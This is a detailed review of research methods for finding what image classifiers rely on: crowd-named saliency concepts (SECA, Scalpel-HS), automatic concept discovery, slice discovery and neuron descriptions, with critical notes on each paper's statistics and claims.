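SECA uses a significance test at the 5% level to discard concepts whose association with the label could easily have arisen by chance. With 300 images and two classes, a V of just over 0.11 is enough to pass. In one experiment with 78 concepts, about four would be expected to pass by chance even if none were related to the label. Balayn and colleagues found that the apparently irrelevant concepts in their tests always had a V below 0.2, so they excluded all concepts below that value from their main results. In their ambulance experiment, stripes had a V of 0.50.

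### Asking about combinations

A developer can also test a combination, such as "stripe AND NOT chassis". The program adds a column that contains 1 for every image with highlighted stripes but no highlighted chassis. If 80 ambulances and 3 vans in the example fit this description, V is 0.57, slightly more than for stripes alone.

Combinations of concepts can reveal associations that single concepts don't. In the experiment, stripes usually indicated an ambulance, but stripes without a flashing light were associated with vans (V = 0.44).

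A developer with no particular question can let the program search. It automatically tests pairs of significant concepts and has two tools for longer combinations. The first looks for association rules, such as "if there are stripes, the label is ambulance", and ranks them by lift. Lift is the share of images with the concept that have the label, divided by the share of all images that have the label. In the example, 86% of the striped vehicles are ambulances, compared with 50% of all vehicles, so the lift is 1.7. A rule with a high lift can still cover few images.

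The second tool is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a label. In an experiment with photographs of pedestrians, one branch predicted the label "male" with 96% accuracy, but it involved five concepts and covered only 25 of the 300 images. With so many concepts and so few images, a tree easily fits coincidences. Balayn and colleagues therefore advise using only the tree's first few questions when data is scarce.

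### Tests with planted clues

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary classifier relies on, so the researchers planted clues in photographs of pedestrians labelled male or female, then trained classifiers on those photographs.

| Planted clue | A top result from SECA | V |
|---|---|---|
| Date on women's photographs, date and time on men's | minute | 0.93 |
| White dates for women, yellow dates for men | yellow year | 0.96 |
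| A combination of time and city name | NOT city AND NOT minute | 0.50 |
| A combination of colour and time | yellow hour | 0.60 |
| Women seen from behind, men from the front | hair, neck | 0.6–0.7 |

The third test was the most demanding. Women's photographs had a date, either alone or with both a time and a city, while men's had a time or a city but not both. Neither the time nor the city distinguishes the groups by itself, so only a combination can reveal the clue. If each version appeared on half of a group's photographs, even a perfect result for this query would be only 0.58.

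SECA found all the planted clues in these tests, but the authors had planted the clues and annotated the images themselves, so they knew what to look for. The tests therefore show that the analysis works when the names are careful and consistent, which names from crowd workers might not be.

The researchers also had only indirect evidence that the classifiers used the clues, namely near-perfect accuracy on the training images. Because the clues were closely tied to the labels by design, any saliency map that highlighted the stamps would have produced a high V, whether or not the classifier used them.

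Another experiment compared two versions of a classifier for lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish that anglers often hold up for the camera. The researchers expected the second version, retrained on these three classes alone, to rely more on the background. Faces (0.65), grass (0.58) and trees (0.47) appeared only in the retrained version's results. The paper also says that only the retrained version relied on water and plates, but its table lists water (0.60) and white plates (0.31) for the original too, with 0.70 for water and 0.35 for plates after retraining.

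### Comparison with an automatic method

Balayn and colleagues compared SECA with ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), a method that needs no annotators. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE. The method cuts about 50 images of a class into pieces of three sizes, runs each piece through the classifier, and groups pieces that produce similar internal activity. It treats each group as a concept and gives it a TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images for which shifting the classifier's internal activity slightly towards that concept would make the class more likely.

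The method can find surprising clues. For photographs of basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked.

ACE returns groups of image pieces without names, so a person still has to work out what each group shows. SECA's developers did this themselves for the comparison and often found only a colour or an ambiguous mixture, such as grey pieces of water, shark fin and shark stomach. For the pedestrians photographed from behind or in front, ACE produced results like "dark grey hair or shirt", whereas SECA named hair, cheeks and necks. ACE also has no simple way to test for the absence of a concept or for two concepts in different parts of an image.

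SECA's results were clearly easier to use, but the comparison was uneven because SECA started with 300 images that people had annotated by hand, while ACE had no annotations. The methods also measure slightly different things. ACE can identify wheels as important for both ambulances and vans, while Cramér's V is higher for concepts that separate one class from another.

### What happened when crowd workers supplied the names

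The researchers then gave the annotation task to workers on Mechanical Turk and compared the resulting concepts with those from their own annotations. Precision is the share of the crowd's concepts that match one of the authors', and recall is the share of the authors' concepts that the crowd also found. These are the results for the retrained fish classifier:

| Detail of the authors' names | Precision | Recall | Average error in V |
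|---|---|---|---|
| Fine ("face", "rice") | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Medium ("human body part", "food") | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Broad ("tench", "background") | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

At the finest level, more than half of the crowd's concepts had no match. Balayn and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in vocabulary, because a program matched the concepts by comparing words. For example, the researchers had written "shellfish" and "sauce" where workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid".

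This explanation is plausible. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe groups of image pieces in one word, and on average only 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. The rise in recall also fits it. But precision hardly improved, and the error in V more than doubled. The researchers had broadened only their own names and not the workers', so the figures don't show whether the remaining mismatches came from different wording or wrong answers. They say the crowd had found most of the apparently missing concepts, but they judged this themselves and give no count. Independent judges could have compared the two lists by meaning, without knowing which came from the crowd.

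Even if the reply is right, mismatched words are still a problem for SECA, because it counts each concept separately. In the authors' own annotations, individual parts of the shark had a V of about 0.65 or less, while the background as a whole had 0.74. Merging the shark's parts into one concept raised its V to 0.83. So whether the classifier seems to rely more on the background or the shark depends on which words the program merges.

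The crowd found the main clues, including water for sharks, grass and people for tench, and plates for lobsters. It missed some small food items, such as corn. Some workers were more precise than the researchers, distinguishing caudal and dorsal fins where the researchers had written only "fin".

### The cost of annotation

Each task contained ten images and took a worker 28 minutes on average. Three workers did each task, so 300 images would require 90 sessions, or about 42 hours of work. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues paid $10.25 an hour, so at that rate the work would cost about $430 plus the platform's commission.

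The figure of 300 comes from an experiment in which Balayn and colleagues compared samples of different sizes with a separate set of 400 annotated images. With 300 images, they recovered nearly all the concepts in the larger set that had a V above 0.2. For concepts above 0.4, 100 images were enough. This shows that a smaller sample gives much the same results as a larger one, but not that those results are correct. The researchers also used their own annotations, and less consistent ones from a crowd might require more images.

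The classifiers had only two or three classes. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, 100 images per class would take about 14,000 hours.

### Does the saliency map show what the model uses?

Workers can name only what the map highlights, so SECA depends on the map being faithful. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a faithful explanation identifies every region that substantially influences the output, and no others.

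A map can look convincing without reflecting what the classifier learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced what a classifier had learned with random numbers, one layer at a time, which should change a faithful map a great deal. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed, and they looked much like the output of a program that traces the edges in a picture. SmoothGrad, the method SECA uses, did better, as its maps changed substantially when the researchers retrained a classifier on randomly shuffled labels. This shows that SmoothGrad responds to what the classifier learned, but it does not prove that the method highlights the right areas.

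*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested SmoothGrad and other methods on classifiers trained either to rely on a small text tag added to images or to ignore it. The researchers confirmed the difference by adding the tag to new images and checking whether the predictions changed. They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, using a similarity score where 1 meant the two were identical.

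| Images | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand x-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Knee x-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dogs | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The SmoothGrad maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the classifier ignored it as when it relied on it. This is a serious problem for SECA because, if tags were common in one class and rare in the other, workers would name them and the analysis would give a high V to a clue that the classifier never used. SmoothGrad also failed to reveal reliance on a blurred background, and people who saw its maps did not reliably reject the faulty classifiers. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations.

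### Removing or adding the concept

Even with a perfect map, a high V would show only that a concept and a label occur together. Stripes and flashing lights are often on the same ambulance, so both can score highly even when the classifier relies on only one. A concept can also score highly because of its location in the image. In one of SECA's planted tests, coats passed the significance test, apparently because they were next to the stamps.

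A developer could test whether stripes influence the label by painting over them in the 90 ambulance photographs and running the classifier again. As a control, the developer would paint over an equally large area of plain bodywork. If covering the stripes changes many labels and covering the bodywork changes few, the classifier relies on the stripes.

The developer can also do the reverse and add the clue to images from other classes. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score is the share of these images that the classifier then moves to the suspected class. If adding stripes to images of 100 vans changes the classifier's label to "ambulance" for 70 of them, the score is 0.7. The score measures the clue's effect directly and requires no saliency map.

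When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five concepts that ACE ranked highest, the classifier failed on more than 80% of the images it had previously got right. Balayn and colleagues did not run such tests on the concepts SECA found.

These tests can also mislead. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that removing part of an image produces a picture unlike any the model has seen. A grey rectangle over an ambulance's stripes might change the label because it looks odd, not because the stripes are gone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that results depend on the size of the removed pieces and on what replaces them. Repainting the area realistically is therefore better than covering it with a blank patch. The developer should remove concepts together as well as separately, because a classifier that accepts either stripes or lights may give the same answer when only one is missing.

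### Teaching a program one concept at a time

*Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes ConceptExtract, a system in which one expert instead chooses a concept and teaches a program to find it. The system cuts images into pieces and displays similar ones side by side, and it can mark those where the model made mistakes. The expert picks four or five examples of a concept, such as orange and black stripes, and the same number of counterexamples. A small program trains on them for less than a minute and finds more pieces that seem to fit. The expert corrects its mistakes, and the process repeats until the results look right. ConceptExtract then calculates the concept's TCAV score and shows how accurate the model is on images that contain the concept.

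In one example, the model had to find lost cargo on roads. The user noticed that it sometimes missed objects in the shadow of a tree, taught the system the concept "shadow", and found that the model did worse on images with shadows in general. The researchers then added artificial shadows to the training images. They measured accuracy as the overlap between the predicted and true areas, divided by the total area the two covered. For lost cargo, this rose from 50.6% to 53.1% in the first model and from 57.4% to 58.6% in a second.

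This is stronger evidence than an association because the researchers acted on the finding and the model improved. But they did not compare shadows with other changes to the training images, so part of the gain may have come from the images being more varied.

ConceptExtract does not depend on saliency maps, and the user needs only a few dozen examples instead of hundreds of annotated images. But it tests only the concepts that the user thinks of or notices on screen. It also works poorly for concepts that the model does not represent well. A search for toy cars, for instance, worked much better with the internal features of a general image classifier than with those of the road model. The two systems could complement each other, with a crowd producing a broad list of concepts and an expert investigating the most worrying ones.

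### Letting a vision-language model supply the names

Balayn and colleagues used people because the image software of the time was not precise enough. One program they tried marked a whole ambulance as a single object and called it a bus. Vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, have since made automatic naming practical. Methods that only group image pieces still need people to name the groups. *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, by Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, describes a successor to ACE and lists automatic naming as future work.

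In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) start by having a language model, GPT-4o mini, suggest 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text, estimates where each phrase applies in an image. A program then identifies which of the classifier's internal features correspond to each phrase and gives little weight to phrases that do not fit.

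The researchers tested the method on 500 classes of everyday images, and on scenes and retinal photographs. They measured how much the classifier's performance fell as they removed the top concepts. On the everyday images, the method scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.94 of the best method without names. On the retinal images, it led 0.95 to 0.86. Generating the names took about 15 seconds per class, while SECA took 42 hours of human work for two or three classes.

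The language model bases its phrases mainly on the name of the class, so it is likely to suggest whiskers but not a date stamp in the corner. SECA's workers could name a stamp because they looked at the highlighted areas. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) comes closer to the workers' approach by first isolating the features that were critical to a decision and then using CLIP to find words for them. For one photograph of a cat, it produced "whisker spots", while an earlier method that described the whole image produced "cushions".

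Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automate the experiments too. Their agent, built on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, suggests a clue, generates or edits images to test it, and looks at how the classifier's scores change. Once it reaches a conclusion, it generates new images with and without the clue, and starts another round if the scores do not differ as expected. The agent found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

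The researchers also tested the agent on 130 artificial classifiers with planted clues. When the clue had a strong effect, a language model judged the agent's descriptions closer to the truth than those of simpler methods about 60% of the time. In ten further classifiers, the agent had to find two clues. It found both in four of the five classifiers that required the two together, but in only one of the five that accepted either. Li and colleagues suggest that it stopped looking after finding the first.

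The agent also did worse when the clue contradicted a stereotype, as with an apron detector that responds mainly to aprons worn by men. The language model's biases probably limited what the agent tested. People have such biases too, but a varied group of workers may not all share them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini are old models, and current ones would probably suggest better clues.

None of these experiments had people and a vision-language model name the same highlighted areas. In a fair comparison, both would do SECA's annotation task on classifiers with planted clues, including some unrelated to the class, such as date stamps. Researchers would then edit images to test every concept either one named, and count how many real clues each found per dollar spent.

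## Comparing what a model relies on with what it should rely on

A saliency map can show that a classifier relied on a chair and the ceiling, but not that it should have relied on the oven. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues therefore built Scalpel-HS, a system in which one group of crowd workers states which concepts identify a scene and another names what the saliency map highlights. The difference between the two groups' answers shows which concepts the classifier missed or wrongly relied on.

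### From one kitchen to a group of errors

Scalpel-HS needs a trained classifier and a set of images. The process has five steps:

1. A program lists the objects in each image and the relations between them, such as "sink next to oven".
2. A second program groups images that look alike and contain similar objects and relations. It picks one image to represent each group, keeping the total distance between the images and their representatives as small as it can. The number of groups equals the number of images the developer can afford to have annotated.
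3. In the "should know" task, workers see a representative image, the name of the scene and the program's list. They reject wrong entries, rate each concept's relevance to the scene from 1 to 20, add anything missing, and select the smallest set of concepts that would identify the scene.
4. In the "really knows" task, other workers name the highlighted objects and relations, much as SECA's workers did, and rate them on the same scale.
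5. A program compares the two sets of answers.

For the kitchen photograph, the first group would list the oven and the second would not. One line of the output is "kitchen, missing oven, conference room", which gives the true scene, the missed concept and the classifier's wrong answer. The system can also report a misleading concept, as in "conference room, extra sofa, living room", where a sofa led the classifier to mistake a conference room for a living room.

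The program then extends each description to the rest of the group. Suppose the kitchen represents a group of 30 photographs, and the classifier's confidence is above a set threshold for 12. The program flags all 12 as likely unknown unknowns that share the missing oven, although nobody has looked at them. Some of the 12 predictions may be correct, and others may be wrong for a different reason. The examples that Sharifi Noorian and colleagues published online include some incorrect descriptions.

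### How many errors it found

The researchers used nine kinds of indoor scene, including kitchens, bedrooms and hospital rooms. They trained two neural networks, ResNet and DenseNet, on 60,000 photographs from the Places collection. They tested the networks on other photographs from Places and on 3,224 from a second collection, MIT67. The paper gives the Places test set as 1,000 photographs, but its other figures imply about 10,000.

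The researchers planted nine biases in the training data so that they would know what the networks had got wrong and why. For example, they removed people from the training photographs of every scene except kindergartens, so that the networks would associate people with kindergartens. They also removed ovens from the kitchens, so that the networks would not learn to recognise kitchens by them. Workers annotated 300 images from each collection, with 300 workers for each of the two tasks.

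The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that really were unknown unknowns) and recall (the share of all unknown unknowns that the system flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For errors that ResNet made on Places because of a misleading concept, Scalpel-HS had a precision of 0.855 and a recall of 0.522, so its F1 was 0.648. UUB, the bandit method that chooses which group of cases to check, had an F1 of 0.472.

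Sharifi Noorian and colleagues report a 31% gain in F1 over UUB, which is the average relative gain across eight comparisons (two networks, two collections and two types of error). The individual gains ranged from 2.5% to 64%, and the average was 44% for misleading concepts and 18% for missed ones.

The paper also says that Scalpel-HS did best on every measure in every setting. Its results show two exceptions, both for concepts that ResNet missed. On Places, UUB had a recall of 0.634, compared with 0.525 for Scalpel-HS. On MIT67, a method that picks the images least like the training data had slightly higher precision, 0.663 against 0.653. The second exception may be a copying error, because the same three scores for that method also appear under DenseNet for the other type of error. Scalpel-HS had the highest F1 in all eight comparisons.

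With 300 annotated images, Scalpel-HS found two or three times as many unknown unknowns as UUB. But UUB needs only a correct label for each image it checks, while Scalpel-HS requires two much longer tasks per image, so comparing them on the same number of images does not show which method finds more errors per dollar.

### Where it did badly

Performance varied widely between the planted biases. These are the results for ResNet:

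| Planted bias | Errors in Places | F1 | Errors in MIT67 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person suggests kindergarten | 488 | 0.71 | 158 | 0.56 |
| Bed suggests bedroom | 618 | 0.75 | 545 | 0.47 |
| Chair suggests conference room | 9 | 0.13 | 13 | 0 |
| Kitchen, oven missed | 45 | 0.44 | 330 | 0.54 |
| Bathroom, sink missed | 60 | 0.36 | 90 | 0.57 |
| Dining room, wine glass missed | 162 | 0.67 | 166 | 0.44 |
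| Living room, sofa missed | 98 | 1.00 | 76 | 0.62 |
| Conference room, woman at table missed | 16 | 0.13 | 207 | 0.08 |
| Kindergarten, boy wearing shirt missed | 47 | 0.12 | 66 | 0.59 |

The paper says the system exposed every planted bias except the chair on MIT67. This overstates the result, because the system found only 5% of the 207 errors involving a woman at a table. The poor results for chairs matter less because there were few errors to find.

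Only two of the planted biases, the woman at the table and the boy in a shirt, involved relations between objects. Workers asked what identifies a conference room would probably not mention a woman at the table, so their answers could hardly reveal that the network had missed her. The "should know" task works best when people consider the missing concept essential, like the oven in a kitchen.

### What the workers contributed

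The researchers also ran Scalpel-HS without either human task, using only the automatic grouping and the confidence threshold. At the full budget of 300 images, the two tasks together improved precision by 26% and recall by 10%. The "should know" task accounted for only about 5% of each. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains, but either way the automatic part could find most of the errors by itself, and the human tasks mainly reduced false alarms.

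These figures measure how many errors the system found. The system described some errors that nobody had planted, such as hospital rooms labelled as bathrooms because of a sink and a counter. The researchers did not test whether the system's descriptions helped developers fix a network.

Nawar's (2023) master's thesis, *A System for Model Diagnosis centered around Human Computation*, applied the same comparison to whole classes. His system measures how often a classifier uses an expected concept when an image contains it. One fish classifier, which he had biased towards backgrounds, used the shark's grey head in 59% of the images that contained it. A scene classifier without deliberately added bias relied on people or children to recognise kindergartens, and on beds or walls to recognise hospital rooms.

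The thesis also shows how hard it is to compare the two lists. If people expect a classifier to use a bird's body and it uses only the belly, somebody has to decide whether the two match. Nawar simulated the crowd with a program that drew on annotations by skilled people, so the results don't show how well real workers would handle such cases.

### Predicting when a system will fail

Scalpel-HS describes errors in a single classifier. An earlier system, Pandora, predicts failures in a system with several parts. Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) presented it in *Towards Accountable AI* and tested it on a program that captions photographs in three stages. A detector lists words for what it detects in the photograph, a language model turns them into 500 possible captions without access to the photograph, and a third component picks the best one.

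Crowd workers corrected the detector's list of objects and activities for 1,000 photographs. They also judged whether each final caption would satisfactorily describe the photograph to a visually impaired person. Pandora sorted the photographs by their objects into 30 groups, such as "kitchen" and "baseball", and built a decision tree for each group to predict whether people would accept the caption. A branch of the tree might show that the caption usually fails if the detector recognises a kite in a baseball photograph.

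Workers accepted 57.8% of the captions overall, but 80% of those for baseball and 100% of those for vegetables. A program that always predicted acceptance would therefore be right 57.8% of the time. A single decision tree for all the photographs, using the workers' descriptions, was hardly better, at 59.7%. Separate trees for each group were right 75.6% of the time.

Part of that improvement came from the grouping alone. In the "trains" group, workers accepted 77.4% of the captions, and the tree's predictions were 77.5% accurate, barely better than guessing that workers would accept every caption. In the kitchen group, where workers accepted 58.6%, the tree's predictions were 76.7% accurate. According to the tree, workers often rejected captions when somebody in the photograph was standing. People preferred captions that named a more specific activity, such as cooking. With about 33 photographs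 per group on average, some of the other rules may be coincidences.

Pandora can also use the detector's uncorrected words instead of the workers' descriptions, and these predicted failures slightly better, with an accuracy of 78.6%. The detector's mistakes are themselves a sign that the system may fail. For example, it reported a cat in 20% of the photographs, although only 3.8% contained one. A running system could use the detector's words to warn users immediately. But the developers needed the workers' corrections to see that the detector was reporting cats that weren't there, and the workers' judgements of the captions to know what counted as a failure.

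Cabrera and colleagues suggest collecting failure reports first and then using methods like Pandora to check them with less manual work.

### Describing unusual images

People can also look for difficult images before anyone has chosen a model. In *Perspective*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked what makes an image atypical of its class. They started with 117,000 photographs from 23 of the classes in the CATS4ML challenge, and a program selected the 10,000 that seemed most unusual. Six of the researchers judged 6,000 of these and crowd workers judged the rest. Together they found 1,925 atypical images.

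The researchers drew up 20 reasons why an image might be atypical and applied them to a random sample of 220. An image could have several:

- 60% showed the object in an unusual context, such as a muffin in a glass.
- 36% showed it in an unusual medium, such as a photograph of a photograph.
- 29% had a setting more typical of another class.
- 29% showed an object with an unusual shape or other feature.

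Only 5% were unusually blurry. This fits the results of CATS4ML, where poor image quality also explained few errors.

Workers need to know what is normal for a class before they can say what is unusual. The annotation tool therefore shows them representative images of the class, a random selection, and images similar to the one they are judging. The researchers compared this combination with each type of image alone, using 50 workers per version. The combination gave the most precise answers, but workers took longer over atypical images. The paper says the tool significantly improved both accuracy and speed, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant in its tests.

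Three image classifiers did worse on the atypical images:

| Classifier | Correct on typical images | Correct on atypical images |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 64% | 43% |
| InceptionV3 | 58% | 39% |
| VGG19 | 56% | 23% |

People's sense of what is unusual therefore helps to predict errors, but it misses many, since the classifiers also failed on more than a third of the typical images. Sometimes a classifier had an easier clue, as when people marked a picture of a small helicopter as atypical of firefighting but the classifier recognised the scene from the smoke. Saliency maps also suggested that one classifier identified typical pictures of canoes by the water, so even a correct answer on a typical image may depend on the wrong feature.

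### Finding failing groups automatically

Slice discovery algorithms look for systematic failures without asking people to describe anything. They use correctly labelled images and the model's predictions to find groups of similar images, called slices, that contain many errors. Domino, a well-known example, uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to group images with similar errors and then find phrases that fit each group.

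A developer still has to interpret the groups. Researchers had often judged these algorithms by whether people could see what the images in a group had in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the conclusions people drew from the groups were correct. They showed groups of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students. In each group, a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Some groups came from Domino, some from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of errors.

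Three students described each group and marked the photographs that fitted their description. The researchers then collected other photographs that matched each description and tested the model on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

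| Source of the group | Photographs fitting the description, out of 20 | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 12.9 | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 12.8 | 49% |
| Random errors | 8.8 | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Groups that looked coherent were no more likely to lead to a correct conclusion. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the algorithms' groups. All three students gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups, and three different ones for 30%.

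A coherent group can mislead just as a set of failure reports can, because the algorithm selects for errors. If it collects 20 photographs of snowy stop signs that the model missed, anyone who looks at them will blame the snow, even if the model does just as well in snow as in other conditions.

One remedy is to find all the cases that match a description before believing it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that starts from a hypothesis and tries to collect every relevant example, including those the model got right. Slice discovery can supply the hypothesis, and SemSlicer can help test it.

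### Newer methods and their explanations

Some recent methods build this check into the search. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model suggests how an object detector might fail, a vision-language model finds matching cases, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common among them. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses written reports and patient data to search for failures in medical image classifiers. It flags a feature, such as the angle of a scan, only if the error rate is much higher with the feature than without it.

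Tests with people remain rare and small. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that all four practitioners in its user study preferred the new method to its predecessor on every criterion, including how coherent the groups were. This preference is weak evidence that the method helps people understand a model, because coherent groups did not lead to more correct conclusions in Johnson and colleagues' experiment.

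An explanation can also be wrong when it comes from a separate model that has no access to the classifier's reasoning. In an example from *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), Domino suggested the keyword "man" and another method suggested "native" for a group of women whom a classifier had mislabelled.

Their own method, CB-SLICE, avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts which concepts are present and then chooses a label from those predictions alone. CB-SLICE finds the concepts whose values most affect the label when changed, groups the errors by the model's predictions for these concepts, and then compares the predictions with the correct concepts. This is close to the comparison in Scalpel-HS, but the developer can directly read what the model relied on instead of asking workers to interpret a saliency map.

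In one example, the model mistook land birds for water birds. CB-SLICE showed that it had wrongly predicted "medium size", a feature that belonged to water birds about 94% of the time. The watery background alone didn't explain the error, since the model labelled about 80% of land birds on water correctly. In other groups, the model predicted the relevant concepts correctly but still chose the wrong label, usually because that combination of concepts was rare in training. A developer would fix that by adding examples of the combination.

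Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known failing groups. For each known group, they took the closest matching group that each method found and checked its ten most representative images. When the two stages of the model were trained together, 83% to 100% of CB-SLICE's images belonged to the known group, compared with 50% to 86% for the best competing method on each dataset. But the concepts the researchers supplied included the ones behind the known failures, such as the background or the colour red. CB-SLICE could not have named these concepts if they had been left out. It also needs correct concept labels for its images, so it moves much of the human work to an earlier stage.

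Most developers do not use concept bottleneck models and will probably rely on vision-language models for descriptions, but these models have their own biases. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested 194 of them for reliance on shortcuts such as backgrounds and objects that often appear together. Models trained on carefully selected data did up to 25% better on their worst-performing group than models trained on the same amount of unfiltered data. Developers could therefore reduce the risk of biased descriptions by choosing a model for the quality of its training data as well as its size.

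Methods that search for groups of errors also need a task with correct answers. *SPELUNKA* (2026) aims to find unexpected associations in vision-language models without such a task. This could reveal problems that no test set covers, but an association is not necessarily a mistake. A model should associate ovens with kitchens, but perhaps not an occupation with one gender. Somebody has to judge whether the model should have each association, and workers make a similar judgement in the "should know" task of Scalpel-HS.

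## Describing a model's internal features and testing explanations on people

Workers in SECA and Scalpel-HS named things in the highlighted parts of a photograph, but researchers also ask people to describe parts of the model itself. A neural network contains thousands of units, often called neurons, and each unit produces a number, its activation, for every input. If a unit's activation is high for pictures of dogs and low for other pictures, the network may be using it to detect dogs.

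Researchers can also show an explanation to people and measure whether it helps them work out what the model relies on or predict what it will do next.

### From human descriptions to automatic ones

To describe a unit, researchers run a large collection of images through the network and select the dozen or so that activate the unit most. A person looks for what these images have in common and writes it down, for example "dogs with spots". This description is a hypothesis, so someone has to test it on new images. If it is right, images of spotted dogs should activate the unit and other images should not.

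*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes Network Dissection, from 2017, as probably the first automatic method. It used Broden, a collection of images whose pixels people had already labelled with concepts. For each unit, a program marks the areas where the unit is highly active and compares them with the areas labelled with each concept. The score is the overlap divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a unit is highly active on 1,000 pixels, the label "dog" covers 800, and 600 pixels belong to both. The total area is 1,200 pixels, so the score for "dog" is 0.5. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's description.

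The same labels work for any image network, but the program can't find a concept that nobody labelled. Methods based on Broden did poorly in Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, probably because Broden lacks concepts such as animal species.

In 2022, Hernandez and colleagues introduced MILAN, a small neural network that writes a free-form description of the images that activate a unit most. They trained it on descriptions written by people. Later methods use general-purpose language models, which need no such training. Describe-and-Dissect uses them to describe the images that activate a unit most. MAIA is an agent that can also generate or edit images to see how the unit responds.

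Researchers have also automated the testing step. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), by three of the crowd study's researchers, describes a method that Bills and colleagues used in 2023 for units inside language models. A language model reads the description of a unit and predicts the unit's activation on various inputs. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

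People now mostly check descriptions that a program has written. They usually look at the images that most activate a feature and say whether the description fits them.

### Why the strongest activations mislead

The usual check measures only recall, the share of the highly activating images that contain the concept. A description can have perfect recall and still describe the unit poorly, because nobody has looked at the images that don't highly activate it.

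A simplified unit might be fully active for the 20 Dalmatians in a collection of 1,000 images and inactive for everything else. The collection contains 400 animals, 120 of them dogs.

| Description | Most activating images that fit | Correlation over all images |
|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 100% | 1.00 |
| Dog | 100% | 0.39 |
| Animal | 100% | 0.17 |

A worker who saw only the 20 Dalmatians would have to accept all three descriptions. The correlation exposes the broad ones because it also counts the dogs and other animals that leave the unit inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues use this formula:

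correlation = average of (*a* − mean of *a*) × (*c* − mean of *c*) / (standard deviation of *a* × standard deviation of *c*)

Here *a* is the unit's activation for an image, *c* is 1 if the image contains the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and the average covers every image in the collection.

A description can also be too narrow. Suppose the unit is half active for another 80 images of spotted things, such as leopards and ladybirds. "Dalmatian" still fits all of the top 20 images, but its correlation falls to 0.70, while "something with spots" scores 0.94. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is one reason descriptions from language models did badly in their study. The models received only the strongest activations and produced descriptions that were too specific.

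### Checking 1,000 descriptions for $720

Calculating the correlation exactly would require people to look at every image. Oikarinen and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers 6 cents to look at 15 images and select those that contained a concept. At that rate, three opinions on each of their 50,000 images would cost $600 per description.

A random sample would be cheaper, but it would often contain no examples of a rare concept, as with a random check for hate pages. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which selects informative images more often and then corrects for the bias this introduces. A model called SigLIP first estimates whether each image contains the concept. The program mostly picks images for which both this estimate and the unit's activation are far from average. If an image was 20 times as likely to be picked as in a random draw, the answer for it counts one-twentieth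 as much. This method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth of the images.

The other problem was that workers made mistakes. In a trial with five units that had clear concepts, such as "lizard", they gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. For a rare concept, this error rate would produce far more wrong selections than correct ones, as with the false alarms in the hate-speech example.

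The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with how likely the concept was to be there in the first place:

probability = *p* × *Y* / (*p* × *Y* + (1 − *p*) × *N*)

*p* is the probability that the concept is present before anyone looks, *Y* is the probability of getting these answers if it is present, and *N* is the probability of getting them if it is absent. Suppose two workers both select an image. Then *Y* is 0.87² and *N* is 0.13². If only 1% of images contain the concept, the probability that this one does is only 31%. If SigLIP's estimate was 50%, the probability rises to 98%, but a majority vote would treat both cases as certain.

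Using SigLIP's estimates for *p* cut the number of answers needed by a further factor of about five, but using 1% for every image was little better than a majority vote. So most of this saving came from the automatic model, and the result blends human and machine judgement.

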